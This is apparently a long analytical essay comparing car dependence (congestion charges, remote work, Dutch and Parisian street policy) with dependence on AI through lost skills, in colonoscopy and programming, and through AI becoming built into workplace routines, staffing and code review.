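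Drivers in Stockholm also had good alternatives. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that transit already carried 60 to 65 percent of motorized trips to and from the center, and 80 percent at rush hour. Eliasson says it is a misconception that drivers "have to" drive, and that how many stop depends on how good the alternatives are. Stockholm's experience supports both claims, but it is weak evidence for what would happen in a suburb where the bus takes two hours.

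Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2017), in *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, found that traffic in both Stockholm and Gothenburg responded less to later increases in the charges than to their introduction. Perhaps the people who could easily stop driving had already done so.

Public opinion changed more than traffic did. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) describes how two-thirds of residents opposed Stockholm's congestion charge before it began, and more than two-thirds eventually supported it. Politicians had promised to follow a referendum held after the trial, and 53 percent of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. It would almost certainly have lost a vote held before the trial.

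### Working from home

The pandemic removed more commutes than any toll has. According to the Census Bureau, the share of American workers who mainly worked from home rose from 5.7 percent in 2019 to 17.9 percent in 2021, and far fewer people drove to work alone. The share working from home was still about 13 percent in 2024.

Total driving recovered anyway. Americans drove about 11 percent fewer miles in 2020 than in 2019, but by 2024 they were driving slightly more than in 2019. The population grew by about 3 percent over those five years, so driving per person was perhaps 2 or 3 percent lower.

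That is about what one would expect from fewer commutes. Commuting makes up 27 percent of household driving, so 8 percent fewer commuters means roughly 2 percent less driving if nothing else changes.

Yunhan Zheng and colleagues found a much larger effect in a 2024 study of American states. They estimated that when the number of people working on site falls by 1 percent, total driving also falls by about 1 percent, and transit ridership by 2.3 percent. The driving estimate seems too high, because people who stay home would also have to give up many other trips. The study covered 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic was also keeping people from shops and restaurants. The larger effect on transit is more plausible, since office workers in city centers were among its most regular riders.

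Remote workers can also move farther from the office. Using payroll records, mostly from small firms, Mert Akan and colleagues found that the average distance between American employees and their employers rose from 10 miles in 2019 to 27 miles in 2023. A small number of people who moved very far account for much of this increase, and many of them rarely make the trip. But one round trip a week from 60 miles away is more driving than five from 10 miles away.

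Remote work weakened office workers' habit of commuting but left the suburbs as they were, and it may even have made distant suburbs more attractive. Neither parent in the invented family can work from home, because their jobs at a hospital and a warehouse have to be done on site.

### The Dutch change of course

Dutch cities were also rebuilding for cars in the 1960s. Utrecht turned part of its old moat into a wide road, and cycling declined steeply as families bought cars. In 1971, traffic killed about 3,300 people in the Netherlands, including more than 400 children. Parents and other protesters blocked streets under the name Stop de Kindermoord ("stop the child murder"). The 1973 oil embargo led to car-free Sundays, and cyclists formed a national union in 1975.

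In the mid-1970s the Dutch government paid for trial cycle routes in The Hague and Tilburg and gave legal status to the *woonerf*, a residential street where drivers must go at walking pace. The network of separate cycle paths doubled in length between 1978 and 1996. Planners also kept many shops in town centers and neighborhoods instead of allowing malls beside highways.

Travel changed less than the streets did. Delft completed a citywide cycle network in the 1980s, but the bicycle's share of trips rose only from about 40 to 43 percent. Nationally, the Dutch made a little more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle when travel surveys began in 1978, and the share has stayed close to that since. The policy's main achievement may have been to stop a decline in cycling that continued in countries such as Britain.

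The Dutch also kept their cars. They owned about 190 per 1,000 people in 1970 and own more than 500 today, and they travel around 70 percent of their total distance by car. But a Dutch ten-year-old can usually get to swimming practice without a parent, and a family whose car breaks down can still get to a food shop. Counting cars would miss most of this reduction in dependence.

The Netherlands started with great advantages. Its towns were flat and compact, most had centers older than the car, and millions of people already cycled. Houten, near Utrecht, shows that a new suburb can also work well for cycling. It grew from a village of a few thousand people in the 1970s to a town of about 50,000, with direct cycle paths to the center and a ring road that makes most car trips across town longer. But Houten's planners designed the paths before most of the houses went up. Adding similar paths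 to the family's subdivision would mean cutting through back yards.

### Paris

Paris changed much faster. From 2001 its mayors added bus lanes and removed parking. In 2007 the city opened a large bicycle rental system, and in 2016 it closed the expressway on the right bank of the Seine. During the pandemic it marked out temporary cycle lanes and later made many of them permanent. In 2021 it lowered the speed limit on most streets to 30 kilometers an hour.

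City counts suggest that car traffic in Paris has fallen by about half since the early 2000s. A regional survey that tracked people by GPS in 2022 and 2023 found that 11 percent of trips within Paris were by bicycle and 4 percent by car. More than half were on foot, and about 30 percent were by transit.

Some of the traffic moved elsewhere. The economist Léa Bou Sleiman found that after the riverbank closed to cars, congestion increased on the ring road and other parallel routes, near which poorer people tend to live. Traffic had also begun to fall before most of the cycle lanes existed, so the lanes can't account for the whole decline.

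Paris started out even more compact than Dutch cities. It has about 50,000 people per square mile, many times the density of an American suburb, and nearly all of them live within a short walk of a metro station. Only about a third of households own a car. The mayors mainly had to take street space from drivers, who were a minority of the city's voters. In the region's outer suburbs, where distances are longer and trains mostly run toward the center, people still make more than half of their trips by car.

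In both countries, people came to need cars less mostly in places where the older layout already allowed it, and even there the change took 20 years or more.

### Replacing homes and replacing cars

Reducing car dependence takes longer when the layout has to change first. Suppose builders replace 1 percent of a region's homes each year with compact ones, whose households drive 30 percent less. After 20 years, a fifth of homes are compact and total driving is 6 percent lower (0.2 × 0.3).

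Both assumptions are generous. American builders complete about 1.5 million homes a year, roughly 1 percent of existing homes, so every new home would have to be compact. A 30 percent reduction would also take far more than doubling the density. The homes would have to be near jobs, shops and good transit.

The table assumes that drivers replace 5 percent of cars each year, always scrapping the oldest. It starts with no electric cars on the road and assumes that all cars are driven equally far.

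| What changes | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of homes a year become compact | Driving −3% | Driving −6% |
| All new cars are electric from the start | Gasoline −50% | Gasoline −100% |
| Electric share of sales rises steadily from 6% to 100% over 20 years | Gasoline −15% | Gasoline −53% |
| Electric share of sales stays at 6% | Gasoline −3% | Gasoline −6% |

If new cars go electric, replacing old cars cuts gasoline use far faster than rebuilding neighborhoods does. If the electric share of new-car sales stays near the current American level, the two save the same amount. Cars' faster turnover helps only when the new cars differ from the old ones, because an American who replaces a gasoline car with another locks in gasoline use for more than a decade.

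Compact homes reduce driving for as long as they stand, while people will have to keep replacing their electric cars. But if only 1 percent of homes became compact each year, the full 30 percent reduction in driving would take a century.

Where homes are already close enough together, a city can make cars less necessary sooner than that. A council can start a bus route, let a grocer open on a corner or build a sidewalk within a few years. For the invented family, a sidewalk along the four-lane road would let the daughter walk the 3 miles home from practice in about an hour, and a protected cycle path would let her ride home in 20 minutes.

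## How people lose or never gain skills they hand to AI

People who hand work to AI can miss the practice they need to learn or keep a skill, just as children who are driven everywhere get less practice at judging traffic. This can happen in fields as different as medicine and programming. A person who can no longer work without AI has to keep using it even if it becomes expensive or stops suiting her, much as parents have to keep driving children who can't judge traffic themselves.

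A doctor who lets software search for tumors may get worse at spotting them herself, and a new programmer who lets AI write his code may never learn to write it. Both are examples of deskilling. An accountant who stopped adding up columns when her firm bought software may be slower at arithmetic, but she may have used the time to learn tax planning, replacing the old skill with another useful one.

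These cases also differ in how hard they are to reverse. The doctor might recover with a few weeks of practice, while the programmer would need all the training he missed. The accountant probably doesn't want to regain her skill at arithmetic.

Researchers can tell whether a skill has changed only by testing people without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that usage records cover huge numbers of people but show only how they use skills they already have. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. In these experiments, people often do better with AI while their ability without it stays the same or falls, depending on how the AI interacts with them. The paper does not claim that AI has been shown to erode learning across society.

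### Colonoscopy with and without a detector

The best-known evidence that people lose a skill through disuse comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced a detector in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the detector arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

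Before the detector arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterward they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The drop was 6 points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors were already skilled. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years of experience.

The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for both. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the detector. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists the season, changes in the mix of patients and other trends over time as possible explanations for the drop. Its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. In the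 study, the number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed at about 0.06, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

Even if the detector caused the whole drop, the doctors could still do colonoscopies without it. Such a drop would be deskilling, but the doctors would depend on AI only if their unaided work was no longer acceptable.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Each doctor worked first without an AI detector, then with one, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

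| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have improved by the end. But three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the improvement almost disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination.

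The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without the detector on some days but still used it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, this kind of deskilling would cause little lock-in, because doctors who gave up the detector would soon recover their skill.

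However, the Norwegian trial is a weak test of whether experienced doctors lose skill. The detector didn't help them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The margin of error is also wide enough to include a fall from 28 percent to roughly 23 percent.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline and the best doctors kept improving. But the experience doctors gained during the study could have hidden a loss of skill. Training with AI may even help doctors build skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures when they later worked independently. However, the study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain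 the result.

The Polish centers used Olympus's ENDO-AID detector, and the Norwegian clinics used version 2 of GI Genius, sold by Medtronic. Both tools only mark possible polyps, so the doctor still does the examination. A chatbot can do a whole task, which leaves its user much less to practice.

### Students and programmers

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how chatbots affect learning among nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some students practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Others used a tutoring version of the same model that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest practiced without AI.

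Practice grades were 48 percent higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127 percent higher with the tutor than without AI. On a later exam that students took on their own, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI. Those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the group without AI, despite their much higher practice grades. The researchers had also given the tutor correct solutions and common mistakes, so it may have helped students partly because it was more accurate.

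*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar loss among working programmers. The researchers recruited 52 people to learn Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once, and gave them 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could write complete solutions when asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

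The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percent of the available points, though the paper gives the gap as 17 percent. The gap was widest on debugging (finding errors in code). Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

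Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
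| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny. The programmers also chose how to use the assistant, so the table has the same weakness as comparisons of people who chose their own neighborhoods. Someone who wanted to understand Trio would ask for explanations, and might have learned it well even without AI. The experiment is good evidence that access to the assistant lowered scores on average, but much weaker evidence that asking for explanations prevents this.

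Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap lasted. More than half of them had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior. The study is therefore mainly about experienced people learning something new.

In the first pilot study, 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite stricter warnings. They may have found it hard to work without AI, or just wanted to finish a paid job quickly.

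Programmers now also use coding agents, which can write and run whole programs with few instructions. Shen and Tamkin did not test an agent, but they expect agents to reduce learning even more than chatbots do, because writing questions to a chatbot at least makes people think about the task.

Years of practice records could show whether such effects last. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It looks for a pattern in their practice records that may indicate AI use. Users who showed more of this pattern generally improved more slowly. The exception was users on the rosters of two elite competitions, one for university students and one for high school students.

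The paper's explanation is that competitions without AI select for people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. But the study is observational and did not measure AI use directly. Users who were losing interest in programming might have both relied more on AI and improved more slowly.

People can also become dependent on AI without losing any skill. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which AI helped consultants without technical training do data science. The consultants couldn't keep doing it without the AI, which the study compared to an "exoskeleton". They were no worse at data science than before, but if it became part of their job, they would need AI to do that job.

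None of these tests would show whether people had gained a different skill. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because a programmer can easily fix small errors with AI or a web search. Someone who forgets how to write such code but gets better at planning and testing programs may be more useful than before, but a test of the old skill would show only a decline.

### A model with a tipping point

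*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a small difference in AI use could grow into complete dependence. In the model, one person does many similar tasks and gives some of them to AI. Her skill grows with practice and decays when she delegates, and she delegates more whenever the AI does better than she does.

Her skill, *s*, runs from 0 to 1, and so does the AI's skill, *a*. The share of tasks she delegates is *p*. The strength of decay is *D*, and *k* sets how quickly she changes how much she delegates. The first equation describes her skill:

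change in s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − D × p × s]

Inside the square brackets, (1 − p)(1 − s) is what she learns from the tasks she does herself. It shrinks as she delegates more or has less left to learn. The equation subtracts from this D × p × s, the skill she loses by not doing the other tasks. The factor s(1 − s) keeps her skill between 0 and 1.

The second equation describes how much she delegates:

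change in p = k × p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

Here (1 − s)² measures how badly she does a task and (1 − a)² how badly the AI does it. The expression in square brackets is positive when she does worse than the AI, so she delegates more, and she delegates less when the AI does worse.

The model has two stable outcomes. In one, she has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other, she has no skill and delegates everything. Between them is a tipping point, where neither her skill nor her delegation changes. This happens when her skill equals the AI's and practice exactly offsets decay:

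s = a and p = (1 − a) ÷ (1 − a + D × a)

With a decay strength of 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, the tipping point is where human skill is 0.5 and people delegate one-third of tasks, because 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 1/3. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the tipping point is where human skill is 0.8 and people delegate only one-ninth of tasks, because 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1.6) = 1/9.

Suppose two programmers and their AI all have a skill of 0.5. The first programmer delegates 30 percent of her tasks. The expression in square brackets in the skill equation is then 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05, so her skill rises above the AI's. She then delegates less and gets more practice, until she no longer needs the AI. The second programmer delegates 40 percent of his tasks, so the same expression is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. His skill falls below the AI's and he delegates more, until he can't work without it.

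The boundary between the two outcomes is a curve through the tipping point, and less skilled people cross it at lower levels of delegation. If the AI's skill is 0.8, someone with a skill of 0.5 crosses it at a delegation level of one-ninth or less. The first programmer, who delegates 30 percent, would therefore also end up with no skill. In this model, better AI makes people more likely to lose their skills, because they keep finding that it outperforms them.

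A fixed rule about delegation would remove the tipping point. If an employer required each programmer to delegate exactly one-third of the tasks, everyone's skill would settle at 0.5, wherever it started. The Polish centers had something like a fixed rule, because the date determined whether the detector ran. A doctor whose skill had declined could not respond by using the detector more, so that study can't show whether people delegate more and more as their skill declines.

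Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data about real people, so the decay strength of 2 is only an example. To estimate the real value, researchers would need to record how much people delegate to AI and test them regularly without it.

The model also assumes that anyone who keeps practicing without AI will eventually reach perfect skill and do better than any imperfect AI. This may make giving up practice look worse than it is. If a person's skill would have stopped improving below the AI's level, she would lose the skill by delegating, but her work could still improve.

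The basic model also leaves out what people can learn from AI. Huang and Vishnoi include this learning in another version, where the dependent person keeps some skill. If learning from AI is as strong as decay, her skill settles at half the AI's level.

### When losing a skill does no harm

Many people who have forgotten how to do long division manage well with a calculator. Losing the ability to work without AI may likewise do no harm if AI is as reliable and stays available, and if people can check its output without the skill they have lost.

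In colonoscopy, the effect of lost skill depends on how often the AI detector is available. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which detectors raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 8 percentage points. A clinic that gains 8 points when its detector is on and loses 6 when it is off, because its doctors have lost some skill, would find adenomas in more patients overall if the detector ran in more than about 43 percent of examinations. If the detector is always on, the lost skill does not reduce this gain. But if the detector adds nothing for experienced doctors, as in Norway, any loss of skill makes the clinic worse off.

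The other condition is also easy to meet with calculators, because anyone can check a division by multiplying or estimating roughly. Checking code is harder, because a program can run well for months before a rare case exposes an error. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, using AI lowered scores most on debugging, a skill people need to catch mistakes in AI-written code. Automated tests can find many errors, and a second AI can find more, but someone still has to know what to test for and notice when both systems are wrong.

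An AI tool can raise the overall detection rate and still do worse at finding the most dangerous growths. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about Okumura's study, points out that doctors in the study found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the detector may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so the patients in the two groups may have differed. But if the letter is right, a clinic that looked only at its overall detection rate would not notice the problem, and its doctors would need their own skill to find the growths that the detector led them to miss.

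Not everyone has to keep the skill. A software team can manage if a few members still understand the code well enough to check it, as long as someone trains their successors. That training depends partly on whether companies keep hiring beginners.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that losing skills can harm people even if AI is reliable and acts in their best interests. He imagines AI that makes better decisions than people do, so that deciding for themselves would only make their lives worse, and they would be like adults under a legal guardian. Krook believes that nothing can make up for losing autonomy, the capacity to determine the course of one's own life.

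Krook's argument goes too far for most of the skills in these studies. A doctor who finds fewer polyps without AI has not lost control of her life, and many people gladly leave their taxes to an accountant. The argument is stronger for the ability to weigh important choices, because someone who has lost that ability can't judge whether to keep relying on AI.

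## How AI becomes part of organizational routines and expectations

A programmer can keep all her skills and still depend on AI if her employer expects twice as much work as she could do without it. Other departments plan around the dates she gives them, and her manager may not fill a vacant post because the team seems to be coping. A test of what she can do without AI would not show any of this. The parent at the warehouse depends on a car in a similar way if her shift ends after the last bus.

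### Organizational routines

An organizational routine is a repeated pattern of work that several people carry out together and that an organization relies on without deciding on it each time. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm retains its knowledge of how to do things mostly by doing them. At an insurance company, for example, nobody knows every step of paying a claim, but each employee knows their own part and when to pass the file on. If they all stop for long enough, some will leave, others will forget, and the written manual won't be enough to restart the work. Nelson and Winter also described a routine as a truce between managers and staff over how hard people work and who decides what. Both sides avoid changing it because that might restart the conflict.

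Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland argued in 2003 that organizational routines can change from within. They separated people's general idea of a routine (its "ostensive" aspect) from what people actually do on a given day (its "performative" aspect). Staff in a claims office, for example, may understand that someone senior checks every large payment. On a busy Friday, the senior person skims the file and signs it. If she does this often enough, her colleagues come to think of a quick signature as a check. AI can enter a routine in the same way. A few people try it, their work goes faster, and the faster version becomes normal without anyone deciding that it should.

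### A team that speeds up

Suppose ten developers maintain the software that an insurer uses to pay claims. Each finishes 20 changes to the code in a month, and the company needs 200. Then they get an AI tool that lets each finish 40. At first they use it when they like and have time to spare. Their managers notice and raise the target to 300. When two developers leave, the company doesn't replace them, because eight people with AI can finish 320. After a year or two the eight are out of practice, and without AI each would finish 16 changes a month, down from 20 before they had the tool.

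| Stage | Developers | Changes expected per month | Changes possible without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is optional | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Target raised | 10 | 300 | 200 |
| Two posts left empty | 8 | 300 | 160 |
| Developers out of practice | 8 | 300 | 128 |

By the last stage, the team would fall 172 changes a month short without AI. The higher target accounts for 100 of these, the smaller team for 40 and lost practice for 32, so retraining the developers would solve little of the problem. To finish 300 changes a month without AI, the company would need 15 developers in good practice, so it would have to hire seven people and teach them a system they had never seen. It could also go back to 200 changes, but by then other departments would have made plans that depend on 300.

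A company can stop at any row of the table, for instance by keeping all ten developers and giving them more time for testing. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (Shirangi and Pittinsky, 2026) uses the term "AI endogenization" for AI's shift from an outside tool to part of how an organization works. In this framework, a company may first concentrate decisions at the top and later hand them back to staff, and neither arrangement has to be permanent. The framework is a theory, and the evidence for the stages in the table is uneven.

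### A company that set out to double its output

The best evidence on raised targets comes from a software company that let researchers study its records. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the shared version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of when each developer used AI.

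The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement made little difference. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising, to about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months and twice its earlier level after nine. This gradual increase looks more like people learning a new way of working than following instructions in an email.

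AI's share of the increase is less certain because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. He and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.46 times, from a model that compares each AI user with coworkers in the same month. Two stricter methods put the average gain at only about 14 and 18 percent, and neither is statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

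The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which is good evidence that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target. It doesn't show that the extra code was worth having.

The company also reorganized its work around the faster pace, mainly in code review. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also wrote less when they reviewed. The share of pull requests on which they left a written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. People could still say that the company reviewed its code, but what they did in a review had changed, much as Feldman and Pentland would predict.

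If this company lost AI, maintaining code that no person had ever reviewed might be a bigger problem than losing its AI reviewers. Its developers would write roughly half as much code, and it has enough human reviewers for that amount. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that this measure can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain.

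The company must have increased its number of active developers by about half, rather than cutting staff, because total pull requests grew about one and a half times as much as pull requests per developer. Conditions there were also unusually favorable for AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on the tools. AI use raised output by an estimated 44 percent in newer code and 12 percent in older code, though the 12 percent could be due to chance. Claims systems are often old, so the insurer's developers would probably gain less than the example assumes.

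### How using AI becomes expected

Some employers now require staff to use AI. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees that using it well was "a fundamental expectation" and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Teams that wanted to hire would first have to show that AI couldn't do the work. Later that year Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who had not taken up AI coding tools.

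Rules like these raise usage figures without necessarily making anyone dependent. Someone who uses AI only because her manager tracks it could stop when the rule ends. Employers can also change their minds. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that Amazon dropped a leaderboard based on tokens, the units of text used to measure AI use, and that Uber spent its AI budget in four months.

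The expectation can also grow without a rule. If checking an AI-written change properly takes an hour and skimming it takes five minutes, a reviewer who checks properly falls behind on her own work, while the whole company benefits from the errors she finds. Each reviewer then has a reason to skim, even if all of them would prefer that everyone checked properly. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) models this kind of situation as a prisoner's dilemma, calls the result "sociotechnical lock-in", and argues that shared standards, such as a rule about what people must check, can prevent it. The paper has no data on real workplaces. The silent approvals at He's company fit the model, but they could also mean that the AI reviewer had already caught most of the errors.

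Developers who set their own targets have also become reluctant to work without AI. The research organization METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks in early 2025 when they could use AI. That August, it began a new experiment with 57 developers, who proposed tasks from their own projects and were told to do a random half of them without AI. METR (2026) called the results unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks that METR had told him to do without it. Another said that working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to "taking an Uber".

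The Next Web's headline is stronger than METR's own claim. METR thinks the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, and it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Participants submitted more than 800 tasks, so many of them evidently could work without AI for $50 an hour. By the test this report applied to drivers, someone who could easily switch but doesn't want to has a preference and is not locked in. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it. Saving that much time is a good reason to prefer AI, but he would have had less choice if an employer had planned on him finishing in two hours.

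AI companies have probably gone furthest in making AI part of routine work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. These are the company's own figures about a product it sells. Its employees' comments are more informative about routines. One had not written any code for about five months, and another felt on bad days, when "everything breaks", that they no longer knew what they had been doing.

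A third employee missed the small favors that colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help getting a script to run. People who ask for this help also learn who understands which part of the system. A team that had stopped asking would have to learn this again if it lost its AI.

### Hiring fewer beginners

The insurer in the example left two posts empty. Some real employers may be doing the same, mostly with posts for beginners, but the evidence is disputed. In August 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to that of young workers in less exposed jobs. In the payroll records they studied, employment of older workers in the most exposed jobs had held steady or grown. One would expect this pattern if AI does the simpler tasks that companies used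 to give to beginners.

Remote work could produce a similar pattern. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are done on a computer, and many of those went remote in 2020. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at a large company got more feedback on their code when they sat near their teammates. If beginners learn less at home, employers have less reason to hire them, with or without AI. But Brynjolfsson and his colleagues still found a decline when they left out jobs that people can do remotely. Remote work is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could explain much of it in software. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back.

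In a 2025 study of individual companies, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini found that those that advertised for people to bring generative AI into their work later employed fewer junior staff than other companies did, mainly because they hired fewer. But these companies may have been planning to reorganize anyway. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or working hours in 11 occupations exposed to AI by the end of 2024. Their data end before coding agents became common.

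Even if AI explains the whole decline, the hiring figures would not show that companies have matched their staffing to AI's actual speed. Some may have stopped hiring beginners because they expect AI to do the work, and may start again if it doesn't. If the insurer hires no beginners for five years, it will have nobody with one to five years' experience of its claims system, even if it then resumes hiring, and it can't quickly hire such people from elsewhere.

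### What happened when AI was unavailable

The best way to find out whether a team depends on AI is to take the AI away. Outages do this briefly. ChatGPT failed for many users for much of June 10, 2025, and every large AI service has had similar trouble. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in American shares fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with recent news. Apparently, some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news, and traded less or waited when they couldn't. This is evidence that people use AI in ordinary work, but it doesn't show strong dependence, because waiting a few hours to buy a share is only a minor hardship.

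How much an outage matters to a team depends on its spare capacity. The insurer expects 15 changes a day from its developers. If they are still in practice, a team of ten can finish ten a day without AI and 20 with it. A one-day outage leaves the team five changes short, and it can catch up in one day when the AI returns. A team of eight can finish eight a day without AI and 16 with it. A one-day outage leaves it seven short, and it needs seven working days to catch up because it can finish only one more change a day than the company expects. After a month of 20 working days without AI, it would need seven months. Leaving two posts empty makes the team much less able to recover, though managers might not notice as long as outages last only an hour.

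He and colleagues analyzed output by month, which would hide an outage of a few hours. Daily records from the same company could show whether output falls during outages and how quickly it recovers.

A longer interruption began in Italy at the end of March 2023, when the country's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy and OpenAI blocked access there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe. In their first paper, which covered about 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, they reported that Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that get around such blocks. In a later version with more than 36,000 users, they found that less experienced programmers did more and better work for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became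 less productive at routine tasks. Because the findings changed, the first result shouldn't be given much weight. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few employers could have raised targets or cut staff because of it.

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in 2026, when AI was much more widely used at work. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored them on July 1, after almost three weeks. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). The blog Remote OpenClaw says many developers turned their attention to setups that could switch between providers, but it gives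 no figures. Fable 5 was also so new that few teams can have built much around it.

In each of these cases, AI was unavailable only briefly, companies had not yet reorganized around it, or users had another model. None of the cases shows what would happen to a team that had raised its targets and left positions unfilled, then had to work for months without any AI.

### Changing suppliers

A household that replaces its Ford with a Toyota no longer depends on Ford dealers, but it still drives to work. Similarly, a company that can easily switch from one AI model to another doesn't depend much on its supplier, but it may still depend on AI, meaning that it couldn't do its ordinary work acceptably without any.

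Dependence on one supplier seems weak in programming. In August 2026 SpaceX bought the maker of Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed November 12 as the cutoff. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

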